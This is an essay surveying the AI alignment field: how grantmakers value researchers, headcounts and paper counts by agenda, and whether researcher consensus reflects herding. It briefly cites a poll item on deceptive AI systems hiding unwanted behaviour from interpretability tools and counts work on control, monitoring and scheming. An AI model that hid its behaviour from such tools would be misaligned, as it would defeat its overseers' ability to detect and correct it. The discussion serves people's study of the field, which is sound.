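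The item most relevant to a large technical agenda stated that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Among the public, 84% agreed, while the panel was almost evenly divided, with a mean of +0.4. One voter took the statement to mean that this would happen at least once, and considered that overwhelmingly likely. Tidmarsh replied that complete disagreement was meant to express confidence that interpretability would basically solve the detection of deception. Someone who expects the tools to catch most deceptive systems might reasonably agree with the statement and still want much more funding for interpretability.

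A commenter who declined to take part said that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. They recommended making every question precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and said they would otherwise put very little weight on the results. Jonah Woodward of CaML agreed that more precision might help but worried that it could make the polls less accessible. Questions about funding probably don't need that much precision. Stating the amount of money, its source and what else it could fund would remove much of the confusion.

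### Exchange rates between grants

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, which appears to date from 2024, describes a blogger's attempt to quantify how readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, valued different goods. The blogger received 61 responses and kept 50, excluding the rest mostly for failing a comprehension question.

The blogger asked for values in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. A respondent who thought creating one new AI journalist was as good as creating two such researchers would give the journalist a value of 2. The blogger didn't use dollars because people who manage different amounts of money value a dollar differently.

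One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker with shared values. The median answers implied that this was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. Readers worked out other ratios, which convert to the following values.

| Good | Value in typical technical researchers |
|---|---|
| A typical AI policy person | 0.7 |
| A typical technical alignment researcher | 1 |
| An AI journalist | 1.2 |
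| A good video explainer | 2 |
| A technical AI academic | 5 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| An extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| A five-point improvement in US AI policy | 65 |

At the $125,000 figure, the last row is equivalent to about $8.1 million (65 × $125,000). A critic found it extremely implausible that a good grantmaker could achieve as much with $8.1 million as a 5% improvement in the policy of a government that spends $6 trillion a year and can bind every leading laboratory. The critic admitted to being biased, but thought respondents had massively overrated the alignment community relative to the US government. Another reader replied that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential, so $8 million might buy such an improvement.

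Much of this dispute comes from the meaning of "five points". The survey defined it as moving the centre of the range of possible US policies from the 50th percentile of good outcomes to the 55th, with the same spread. If outcomes follow a bell curve, that is a shift of only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The shift would be worth far more to someone who thinks US policy could turn out either superb or disastrous than to someone who expects all the likely policies to be similar. One commenter saw little difference between policies in that range and would probably have chosen the 32.5 video explainers instead, which were equal in value according to the median responses.

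Another commenter objected to comparing typical researchers with typical policy people, because technical researchers usually have about five years of study and work experience and the policy person in the survey had much less. This commenter would have valued someone who really knew how government works at more than ten times the person described. So the values of 0.7 and 1 don't conflict with the summit's preference for policy over technical research, because respondents were comparing people with particular qualifications, and they valued an extraordinary policy person far above a typical researcher.

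Comparing medians can also be misleading. Suppose three people value good A at 1, 2 and 9 units and good B at 9, 1 and 2 units, in that order. Both medians are 2, so the goods look equally valuable, but the first person values B nine times as much as A, and the other two value A at least twice as much as B. To find out how respondents would trade video explainers for academics, an analyst would need to calculate each person's ratio before taking a median, which anyone can do with the raw data.

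A reader who analysed the data found that respondents who valued one policy item highly tended to value other policy items highly too, and that the same held for outreach and technical work. This is some evidence that people weren't answering at random. The blogger found that the results barely changed when people with policy experience were separated from those with technical experience, or when the most trusted respondents were given more weight. This slightly eases the concern that respondents favoured their own area, although 50 readers of one blog may share other biases.

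To decide what to buy, a funder needs prices as well as these values. A commenter with knowledge of MATS's finances said that the rounded figure of $100,000 was four or five times the actual cost of adding one person to a cohort. On that basis, $1 million would add 40 to 50 people to MATS, while respondents considered $1 million worth only eight researchers, so MATS would seem to be badly underfunded.

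Another commenter thought MATS probably should get more money but pointed out a flaw in this argument. The blogger had asked about a typical graduate, but extra money pays for the last person admitted, who will usually be weaker. The commenter added that participants have often already spent hundreds of hours learning about the field at someone else's expense. The commenter who knew the programme's costs replied that mentors choose people by their own criteria, so there is no single ranking of applicants, and that the latest cohort was the largest and, according to mentors, the most skilled. Even if there were a single ranking, this commenter guessed that the last person admitted would be worth perhaps a little under 80% of a typical participant, which would lower the ratio to three or four.

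## Where do alignment researchers actually work?

The number of researchers working on each agenda roughly follows the order in which AE Studio's respondents ranked the agendas in 2024. Many work on evaluations, interpretability and methods for present models, and few work on theory. The counts also support the complaint that few people study how AI agents behave in groups, an area that specialists rated highly. The exact numbers are much less certain, because whoever compiles a count must decide who does safety research and which agenda each person belongs to, and those choices can easily double a figure.

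### Counting people

The most detailed estimate of the field's size is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that measures effort in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. It estimates about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety research and about 500 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. The same writer had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022.

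The writer listed every technical organisation they knew of, looked at its team page, its LinkedIn presence and its publications, and then made what they described as an intuitive guess at its size. This produced 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. Each organisation went into a single category, and adding up the entries gives these totals:

| Category | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 190 | 31% |
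| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | 2% |
| Control of untrusted models | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Seven smaller categories | 26 | 4% |

Readers objected most to the figures for the large labs, which were 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The writer said they had counted only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and conceded that this could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time.

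Assigning each organisation a single category is at least as big a problem. All 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers, but the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 13 safety-related teams at the company, including teams for control, character training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). Reclassifying 23 of the 40 under those other kinds of work would put interpretability behind evaluations.

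Another commenter noticed that the writer's estimates for past years had risen since the 2022 post. If they rose because the writer keeps discovering people who were already in the field, the true present total may be 50–100% higher than the current estimate, or between 900 and 1,200. The writer replied that the new post uses a simpler model of growth and covers more organisations, and the wider coverage amounts to the commenter's explanation.

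The simpler model counts every organisation at its present size from the year it was founded, so it gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. This overstates the early headcounts and makes growth look slower than it was, so the post's growth rate of 21% a year is probably too low. Even at that rate, the 604 FTEs in 2025 would grow to about 730 a year later.

### Counting agendas

The *Shallow Review* divides the field much more finely, into 74 agendas, and gives a headcount range for most of them. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so many of the ranges are very wide. For example, they estimate 5 to 50 FTEs for control and 10 to 100 for monitoring models' written reasoning. The review covers work from December 2024 to November 2025, and the table adds up the entries in each of its parts.

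| Part of the review | Agendas | Papers and posts | Sum of FTE estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of current models | 25 | 222 | More than 800 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 384–934 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | More than 360 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 14–73 |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 62 | 40–65 |
| Getting AI to solve the problem | 5 | 25 | 20–80 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 3 | 13 | 12–115 |

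The same person can appear under several agendas, so these sums are not headcounts. For example, someone who breaks a model's activity into recognisable features and then uses them to catch deception could be counted two or three times. Some agendas, including agent foundations, also have no estimate. Still, the low end for interpretability is three times the 122 in the growth analysis. Double counting is unlikely to be the only reason, since the review also includes many academic groups that the growth analysis leaves out.

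More than 500 of the FTEs in the first row come from one entry, "iterative alignment", which means nudging a model towards better behaviour by training on its outputs. The compilers say this many people work on it "in some sense", because most laboratories have teams that use it to turn a raw model into a product. Including those teams nearly doubles the size of the field. They make models follow instructions, which is alignment by most definitions, but they would do much of the same work if nobody worried about catastrophe.

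The review puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large developers, "not counting the AIs". That qualifier was a joke, but Anthropic now has AIs doing alignment research, and no headcount includes them.

The lists of papers contain some mistakes too. A commenter familiar with AE Studio's work reported that all three titles under its entry were invented, although the links led to real papers with other names. The commenter also said that a critique listed there did not exist, and suspected that a language model had made the errors and the compilers had missed them. A few such errors would have little effect on the totals for large agendas, but an agenda with three or four papers could look quite different after a correction.

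### Counting papers

A more systematic but narrower project in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Based on titles and abstracts, the model classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
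|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Robustness to adversarial inputs | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Six other topics | 53 | 2% |

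Conference papers are a poor measure of some agendas. Only nine in eight years were on control, whereas the Shallow Review found 22 papers and posts on it in one year. Researchers in the newer areas often publish on forums, on company websites or as preprints, and the compilers warn that their data show how safety fits into machine learning as a whole, not everything that safety researchers do. A government institute that tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may also want to keep the details private, so the three papers on biological risk are weak evidence of how many people work on it.

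*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers 9,439 generative AI papers from five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classes 1,178 of them (12%) as safety and reliability research. That is three times the share at the conferences. Part of the difference must come from the choice of institutions and part from the definition, because the conference project classed reliability papers separately.

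The project's compilers also searched for the organisations and funders behind each paper, and linked only about 600 papers to a safety organisation or safety funder on their list. The proportion fell from five out of nine in 2019 to 150 out of 954, or 16%, in 2026. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which is far too few to change the overall result. Most of the growth in safety papers comes from people outside the community that runs the surveys.

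This limits what the surveys can show about "the field". A machine learning professor whose students write about adversarial robustness may never have seen AE Studio's forum posts. Direct invitations from O'Brien and colleagues had a better chance of reaching such people.

### What companies publish and funders ask for

Before it surveyed specialists, IAPS counted companies' papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorts them into nine approaches. It adds two approaches that academics and non-profits had begun to explore but the companies had not published on. These are the safety of interacting AI systems and the control of untrusted ones. DeepMind had written about interactions between AI systems in general, but not specifically about making them safe.

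The data are noisy. IAPS's summary on the EA Forum gives a total of 80 papers, while its web page gives 61. The interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy checked the area he knew and estimated that the dataset missed about half of what DeepMind's interpretability team had published in the period (comment on Stein-Perlman's link to the study, 2024, *IAPS*). A count of zero papers on a subject is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though it would be odd for a search to miss every paper on a subject that the companies took seriously.

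The gap in control, one of the two, has since narrowed. By late 2025 the Shallow Review listed all three companies among the groups working on it. An agenda can evidently go from no company papers to several active teams in little more than a year, so a 2024 claim that an agenda is neglected needs checking before anyone funds work based on it.

Funders publish lists of the research they want. The largest recent example is the 2025 call from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which named 21 areas of technical research and offered about $40 million. An even split would give each area about $1.9 million, less than a fifth of the $10 million that O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists to imagine. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team has also run a £30 million fund, the Alignment Project.

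Open Philanthropy's preferences matter more than most funders'. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute, and the Shallow Review lists it as a funder of at least 24 of the 74 agendas. Those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. Universities, companies and governments pay for most of the rest, and few of them publish a list of neglected areas.

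A funder's list is weak evidence of neglect. A funder may name an area because nobody works there, because good applicants already do, or because its own staff understand the subject. None of these sources measure funding, either. The Shallow Review states that it doesn't collect funding figures, so readers can't use it to check whether an agenda is short of money rather than people. The funding needed per researcher can vary a lot, since a theorist may need little more than a salary while someone who trains large models needs expensive computing power.

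### How concentrated is the field?

AE Studio says on its website that the field's talent concentrates on a handful of agendas. One way to test this is to calculate the effective number of agendas, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each agenda's share of researchers. If four agendas have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the researchers, the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the effective number is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. It would be 4 if the researchers were split equally among the four agendas, and 1 if they all worked on the same one.

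The measure reflects how evenly researchers are spread across approaches, not just how many approaches they cover. In the earlier example of 100 researchers and 50 plausible approaches, it equals 10 when ten people work on each of ten approaches, but only 3.8 when 51 people work on one approach and one person works on each of the other 49.

For the 604 FTEs in the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the 17 original categories give an effective number of 5.3. That does sound like a handful. But the result depends heavily on where the categories begin and end, as the same 604 people show under other groupings:

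| Grouping | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Interpretability and evaluations merged, as in AE Studio's survey | 3.9 |
| Original 17 categories | 5.3 |
| Interpretability split into 14 equal agendas | 6.6 |
| Miscellaneous split into ten equal agendas | 9.9 |
| Both splits | 15.8 |

Merging two agendas with shares a and b always lowers the effective number, because it adds 2ab to the sum of squared shares. Interpretability has a share of 0.202 and evaluations 0.166, so merging them would add 0.067 to the original sum of 0.190. Splitting an agenda lowers the sum and raises the effective number.

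The equal splits are invented, but it is reasonable to divide these categories. The Shallow Review splits interpretability into 14 agendas, and "miscellaneous" contains organisations as different as DeepMind, the MATS training programme and a Stanford research centre, so those 190 people are hardly pursuing a single agenda. The original figure of 5.3 is therefore probably too low if an agenda means a shared method, but it may be about right if it means a broad strategy.

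The number would be more useful for tracking change. If somebody applied the same categories every year and the number fell from 5.3 to 4, the field would have become more concentrated by that definition, even if the categories were flawed. The Shallow Review redraws its categories each year to fit the work it covers, so comparing its editions this way would require reclassifying the older entries.

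### "Almost nobody" or a few hundred?

In June 2026 a dispute broke out over a much simpler count. Nguyen and Barnett (2026) wrote in *PSA* that almost nobody was working on alignment. They had met someone who assumed that much of the safety community was directly trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI, and they wanted to correct that impression. After objections, they called their original title unnecessarily provocative and narrowed it to direct work on aligning superintelligence. Both work on AI safety but don't count their own work as alignment.

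Their list was short:

- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a theoretical programme of Paul Christiano's
- probably Sequent, a non-profit that had just announced itself
- parts of Google DeepMind
- some scattered people at universities or working independently.

They classified most other safety research, such as capability evaluations, control and demonstrations of risk, as indirect. They considered the classification debatable for research on how misalignment arises and for methods of making current models behave well, some of which might carry over to future models.

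The commenter who replied to *PSA* in most detail estimated that probably a few hundred people do "direct alignment work", including techniques for supervising more capable systems, research on how honesty or cheating generalises from training, interpretability, and red-teaming of models' behaviour. They agreed that there has been much more investment in gradual improvements than in methods that would work at any level of capability, and that many people underrate these methods. But they thought it was a stretch to define alignment in a way that excludes gradual work.

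Those who say "almost nobody" works on alignment and those who say "a few hundred" people do could accept the same headcount, since they may disagree only about which work counts as alignment. In the 2025 growth analysis, agent foundations and other theory have 12 FTEs, which fits "almost nobody". Adding interpretability, the safety of language models and of reinforcement learning, and the monitoring of models' reasoning brings the total to 249, which fits "a few hundred".

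Several commenters tried to work out what qualified research for the short list. One asked why ARC's ambitious and speculative form of interpretability counted when work building on current interpretability did not. Another pointed out that debate, which the list includes under DeepMind, is a way of producing training signals and doesn't work at every level of capability either. This commenter suggested separating methods meant for AI systems of any capability from methods meant for the first superintelligent systems, which might then help align their successors. The second task could be much easier. A third proposed the term "meta-alignment" for work that should help someone solve the problem later, and put much of the research at Anthropic and Redwood in that category.

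The choice of definition reflects a disagreement about how much superintelligent systems will differ from today's models. People who expect a large difference have little reason to count work on today's models as progress on aligning superintelligence. One commenter argued that difficult theory is the better bet because experiments on superintelligence require somebody to build it first, which could kill everyone. The person who wrote the detailed reply expects developers to align slightly superhuman systems first and learn as they go. A headcount can't settle this disagreement, but it would be clearer if it stated which future systems the work is meant for.

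The narrow count could change quickly if Sequent grows as planned. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which studies the theory of how models learn, founded Sequent because they doubt that alignment is on track. They think the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone confidence in a system before it is trained. Sequent hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Even 40 would be more than three times the number of theorists in the 2025 headcount, though some staff will have moved from organisations already counted there.

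### Do people work where the ratings are high?

The next table lists the counts for each of AE Studio's four groups, in the order its respondents ranked them. The headcounts come from the growth analysis, the second column from the Shallow Review and the third from the conference project. The categories map only approximately onto the groups, and the table omits work that fits no group, including all 190 miscellaneous FTEs.

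| Group, in order of rated promise | FTEs, 2025 | Papers and posts, 2025 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and interpretability | 222 | 385 | 1,032 |
| Methods for present models | 147 | 210 | 1,021 |
| Having AI solve the problem | No category | 37 | 164 |
| Theory | 12 | 65 | 27 |

The first two groups are large by every count, but which is larger depends on what each one includes. The conference column counts red-teaming papers under evaluation, as the Shallow Review does. Moving those 286 papers to the second group would put it ahead by 1,307 to 746. Adding the 500 or more people who do iterative alignment to the second group would also make it the larger one by headcount.

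Theory has the fewest conference papers but comes ahead of the third group in the Shallow Review, probably because the review also covers the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where theorists often publish. Very few people work on theory. Respondents' favourite groups are therefore among the largest and their least favourite is among the smallest, so high ratings for evaluations and interpretability don't by themselves show that those areas need more people.

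Multi-agent safety is the clearest case of a highly rated area that gets little work. All six of its areas were in the top 18 of the IAPS survey, yet it has 11 FTEs in the growth analysis, 2% of safety papers at the conferences, and no company papers in IAPS's count up to July 2024. The Shallow Review lists 62 papers, but only 24 of them are about aligning several AI systems with each other or with people, and most of the others are about whose values an AI system should follow. The main weakness in this evidence is that so few specialists rated these areas.

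Control of untrusted models was a similar case in 2024. It ranked 15th in the IAPS survey and had only 11 FTEs in the growth analysis, but the companies have since become interested in it, so it is harder to call neglected now.

Specialists rated securing AI systems against theft and tampering as important but hard to advance, and the counts don't show how well staffed this work is. The growth analysis counts 21 FTEs in AI security, mostly at small firms. The Shallow Review leaves out highly secure datacentres and automated cyber defence, and neither source counts companies' own security staff.

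Guests at the Summit on Existential Security most often chose advocacy as the kind of work that needed significantly more resources. The growth analysis lists about 79 FTEs in organisations it classes as advocacy, compared with 604 in technical research. This gap supports the guests' view if the two deserve roughly equal effort, though a campaign may need far fewer people than a research programme.

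A voter in CaML's polls complained that hardly anyone works on agent foundations, and the counts of eight FTEs and 27 conference papers support this. Sequent's founders could make a similar case for their own subjects. The Shallow Review estimates that 5 to 10 FTEs work on proofs that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power, a programme it links to the UK institute. It estimates 10 to 50 for the study of how models develop during training, which it links to Timaeus. But specialists in the IAPS survey gave low ratings to most of the theoretical areas they were asked about. The low staffing is a reason to hire if Sequent's founders are right about these agendas, but appropriate if the specialists are.

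## Does agreement among researchers show herding?

Agreement alone doesn't show herding, because researchers who each weighed good evidence and researchers who copied one another could give the same ratings. Herding means choosing an agenda because others chose it, when one's own evidence would have favoured a different one. Some researchers say this happens in their field, and there is better evidence that hiring favours established agendas. But there is a strong case that evaluations and interpretability became popular because they became more useful. No existing survey can show how much each of these contributes to the agreement.

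### Four ways to reach agreement

Suppose 70 of 100 alignment researchers think interpretability is the most promising agenda. Shared evidence may explain their agreement, if they saw the same results and independently drew the same conclusion. They could still be wrong. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it was the recent breakthrough. Filan wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with language models.

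The second explanation is imitation, where a few people studied the agendas and the rest adopted their conclusions. The third is incentives. Interpretability may offer more jobs, grants and publishable results, so people choose it and perhaps come to believe in it later.

Selection is easier to overlook because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Suppose 50 newcomers start on interpretability and 50 on theory. Two years later, 40 of the first group and 15 of the second have made enough progress, or found enough funding, to stay. Interpretability now has 40 of the 55 remaining researchers (73%), although nobody copied anybody. Selection can also affect who answers a survey, as critics of the sample at the Summit on Existential Security pointed out.

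These explanations can easily be true together. A student might try interpretability because a friend did, stay because it pays, and become convinced by the results.

### How a cascade works

In 1992, two separate economics papers showed that sensible people can make a mistake by copying one another. In one of them, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gave researchers who choose to work on a "hot" topic as an example of this copying, and explained the problem with two restaurants. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better and a 49% chance that B is. Of 100 diners, 99 have private tips that favour B, but the one whose tip favours A chooses first. The second diner realises that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels the second diner's own tip for B, so the second diner relies on the initial odds and also picks A. The third diner learns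 nothing from the second's choice, so reasons the same way and picks A too. All 100 eat at A, though their combined tips make it almost certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studies a version in which neither option starts ahead. Suppose researchers choose between agendas A and B, one of which is better. Each has private evidence that points to the better agenda 60% of the time. They choose in turn, seeing the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. The names below come from a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021).

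1. Ann goes first and follows her own evidence, so her choice reveals what it was.
2. Bob chooses the same agenda if his evidence agrees with Ann's. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If Ann and Bob chose the same agenda, Carol joins them even if her own evidence points the other way. Ann's evidence certainly favoured that agenda and Bob's probably did, which together outweigh Carol's.
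4. Everyone after Carol knows that she would have made this choice whatever her evidence was. Her choice therefore tells them nothing, and they follow for the same reason she did. This is an information cascade.
5. If Ann and Bob chose different agendas, their evidence cancels out and Carol starts again as if she were first.

Suppose A is the better agenda. Ann chooses it with probability 0.6. If she does, Bob chooses it with probability 0.8, because his evidence favors A 60% of the time and the coin toss picks A in half of the other cases. They both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. They both choose B with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½), or 28%. In the remaining 24% of cases they split, and the process starts again with Carol.

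The chance that the cascade eventually settles on B, the wrong agenda, is 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 37%. If private evidence is right with probability p, the chance of a correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

which is about 63% when p = 0.6. That is barely better than the 60% that each researcher would manage alone. If 100 researchers pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time. Cascades also start early, and there is a 94% chance that one has begun after only four people have chosen.

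The model shows that agreement in a survey can be weak evidence. If ten researchers independently reach the same view from evidence of this quality, an observer should be about 98% confident that they are right. If the ten chose in sequence and the first two started a cascade, the observer should be only 63% confident, even if another thousand researchers followed.

A few respected people can make a field slightly less accurate. If Ann's evidence is right 61% of the time and everyone knows it, Bob and everyone else follow her. The field is then right 61% of the time instead of 63%, because it uses only Ann's evidence.

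Cascades are also fragile. If Carol's evidence disagrees with Ann's and Bob's choices, she follows them with only 53% confidence. One public result against the popular agenda would make the next person rely on their own evidence again, even if it were no more reliable than a single researcher's private evidence.

### Where the model fits research careers

Parts of the model describe alignment research fairly well. People enter the field one after another and can see what others are working on. Few newcomers have time to assess every agenda, so they have to rely on other people's judgment. Bikhchandani and colleagues made a similar argument about physics in 1992. They argued that few physicists can examine the evidence for every major theory, so a theory's adoption should depend partly on the reputation of its early supporters.

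The assumption that people see choices but not reasons fits much less well, because alignment researchers publish papers and argue at length on public forums. A newcomer who reads why Bob chose interpretability can find out that he tossed a coin. However, researchers don't write down some of their reasons. Euan McLean, who conducted the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, started the project partly because many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

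In the basic model, one person's choice also doesn't change what the same choice is worth to anyone else, but in research it does. A crowded agenda has fewer easy problems left, which should push people away, but it also has more mentors, shared software and readers, which attract them. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 review that effects like these can strengthen a cascade or work against it.

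Careers are also more flexible than the model allows. Ann must make one permanent choice, but a researcher can spend a month on an idea, split their time or switch agendas next year. These small adjustments reveal private evidence that an all-or-nothing choice would hide. If a researcher moves one day a week from interpretability to theory, colleagues learn something about that researcher's evidence, even if interpretability remains their main job.

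The most important difference is that nobody in the basic model learns how the choices turned out, whereas researchers run experiments and publish the results. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that occasional public information makes a correct cascade much more likely. With private evidence that is right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade after 1,000 people is 81% with no public signals, 86% with an average of one over those 1,000 choices, and 98% with ten. A lasting mistake about a research agenda would therefore require results that are rare, misleading, or irrelevant to the question that matters.

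### Complaints about deference

The direct evidence for imitation is mostly researchers' opinions about other researchers. Respondents to AE Studio's survey complained that the field was insular and dominated by a few thought leaders, but the company did not say how many made these complaints.

Of the 17 people McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, eight thought the field was too insular and four thought its members did not think enough for themselves. One of the four, Alex Turner, worried about "hero worship" of thought leaders. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without realising it, and Filan thought too many newcomers look for the officially approved way to get involved.

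The other 13 did not necessarily disagree with the four. McLean asked an open question about the field's mistakes, so the counts include only people who raised each complaint unprompted. Four out of 17 is quite a lot for an unprompted complaint. But McLean chose the interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, so they may include more critics than a random sample would.

Insularity and herding are also different complaints, and only herding is about imitation. Most of the interviewees' complaints about insularity concerned the field's relations with outsiders. They said the field dismisses AI ethicists, publishes too little in academic venues, ignores the social sciences and uses off-putting jargon. A field can have all these faults even if its members disagree strongly with one another.

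Using these complaints to explain the survey results raises another problem. McLean named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as examples of the leaders people defer to. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are best known for abstract arguments about risk, and nine interviewees thought the field had relied too heavily on such arguments. If researchers were simply copying these two, theory should have done well in AE Studio's survey, but it came last. Christiano is a less clear case because he has done theoretical work but has also argued for aligning systems much like present ones. Deference may have had more influence on what researchers fear than on which agendas they prefer.

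Interviewees favoured interpretability and evaluations even though McLean had asked them not to defer to others. Six named mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's workings, as a top direction, but two spoke against it. Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt thought the field should put more effort into testing models' outward behaviour, relative to interpretability. These answers are only modest evidence against pure imitation because, if Jorgensen is right, people can't always tell which of their views are their own.

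### Jobs, funding and status

The evidence on hiring is more concrete. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd, 2024) draws on 31 interviews that the training programme MATS held with researchers, funders and leaders of organisations. It sorts the people they wanted into three types: Iterators, who run experiments and develop ideas within an established agenda; Connectors, who create new agendas; and Amplifiers, who manage projects and help other researchers. According to MATS, Iterators were most in demand on safety teams at the large AI companies, at technical organisations with fewer than ten staff, and in independent research. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, and none of these groups put Connectors first.

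MATS Research held another 23 interviews in late 2025 and again found a strong preference for Iterators. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they wanted recruits who could contribute immediately. The best recommendation was having worked with someone at the organisation or having an endorsement from a trusted colleague. A newcomer who wants such an endorsement has a good reason to join a well-known researcher's project, whatever they privately think of the agenda.

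This shows that most jobs come with a set agenda, but not that the agendas are all the same. If ten founders each start an organisation around a different idea, all ten will want people to carry it out, and the field will be diverse even though few of its employees chose their direction freely. John Teichman, who conducted the later interviews, described a similar pattern, in which one person with a new agenda starts an organisation and everyone else iterates. Demand may also be changing, since most of the technical organisations in the later interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more routine work.

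Funding may have the same effect. In a comment on AE Studio's results, MATS said that funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms. That would keep some unusual agendas small even if many researchers liked them. The funders would probably say that most speculative proposals should be rejected.

*The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) gives a more hostile account, based mainly on selection. It compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In its example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each have a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, discovers how hard it is, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob works on debate between AI systems and gets some small results. He and his funders feel that he is making progress, so he stays.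 Over time the field fills with people like Bob, because funders can measure whether a researcher is making progress but not whether the progress will matter.

The essay also gives a psychological explanation. A researcher glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to start on it, and turns to something easier. Friends and colleagues treat the easier work as useful, which gives the researcher enough encouragement to continue.

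The selection argument is plausible, and it doesn't require researchers to be foolish or dishonest. But the writer assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and doesn't argue for this in the essay. The writer also admits that, under the selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. If so, Bob's results would be a good reason to fund him. One reviewer replied that much of what the writer calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising problems by tractability, and that most of the rest reflects the writer's taste for research that resembles physics.

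Other writers place more weight on status. AE Studio suspected that prestige draws people to evaluations and interpretability. In support, it cited an essay by the investor Paul Graham, who advises people torn between two equally admirable kinds of work to choose the less prestigious one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) called mechanistic interpretability probably the field's "most broadly respected direction". That supports the premise that interpretability had high status, but respect can result from good work as well as attract people to it. A related argument is that companies like interpretability because understanding a model's internals may help them build better products.

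*What just happened?* (2026) is the most personal account, by a writer who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI. The writer reports joining OpenAI in large part for money, prestige and closeness to power, and recalls voting down a critical forum post, probably for fear that the alignment community would alienate the company. The writer argues that researchers can nearly always think of a scenario in which their preferred work helps, so incentives shape which scenarios they find convincing, and concludes that nobody should now defer to the field's consensus about which research will help.

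This is a credible account of how an incentive can become a sincere belief, but it is mostly about people who made language models more capable in the name of alignment. It does little to explain why researchers prefer interpretability to theory, and the writer praises Anthropic's early interpretability research.

Incentives also explain researchers' choice of jobs better than they explain anonymous ratings. Answers to AE Studio's survey were anonymous, so calling evaluations promising couldn't help anyone get a job. The popular groups have both large headcounts and high ratings. If researchers had taken jobs in evaluations only for the salary, they could have said so without risking their jobs, and the agenda would have had many staff but low ratings. So if incentives account for the ratings at all, they must have changed what researchers believe or influenced who stayed in the field.

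### The case that researchers followed the evidence

Evan Hubinger gave the simplest version of the case against herding in *Big Picture AI Safety*. When MIRI did most of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best available option. By the time of the interview, Hubinger thought the best work was all empirical, and that such work had looked far less attractive three or four years earlier. On this account, researchers changed their minds because they now had capable models to study. Models have become much more capable since the interview, which strengthens the argument.

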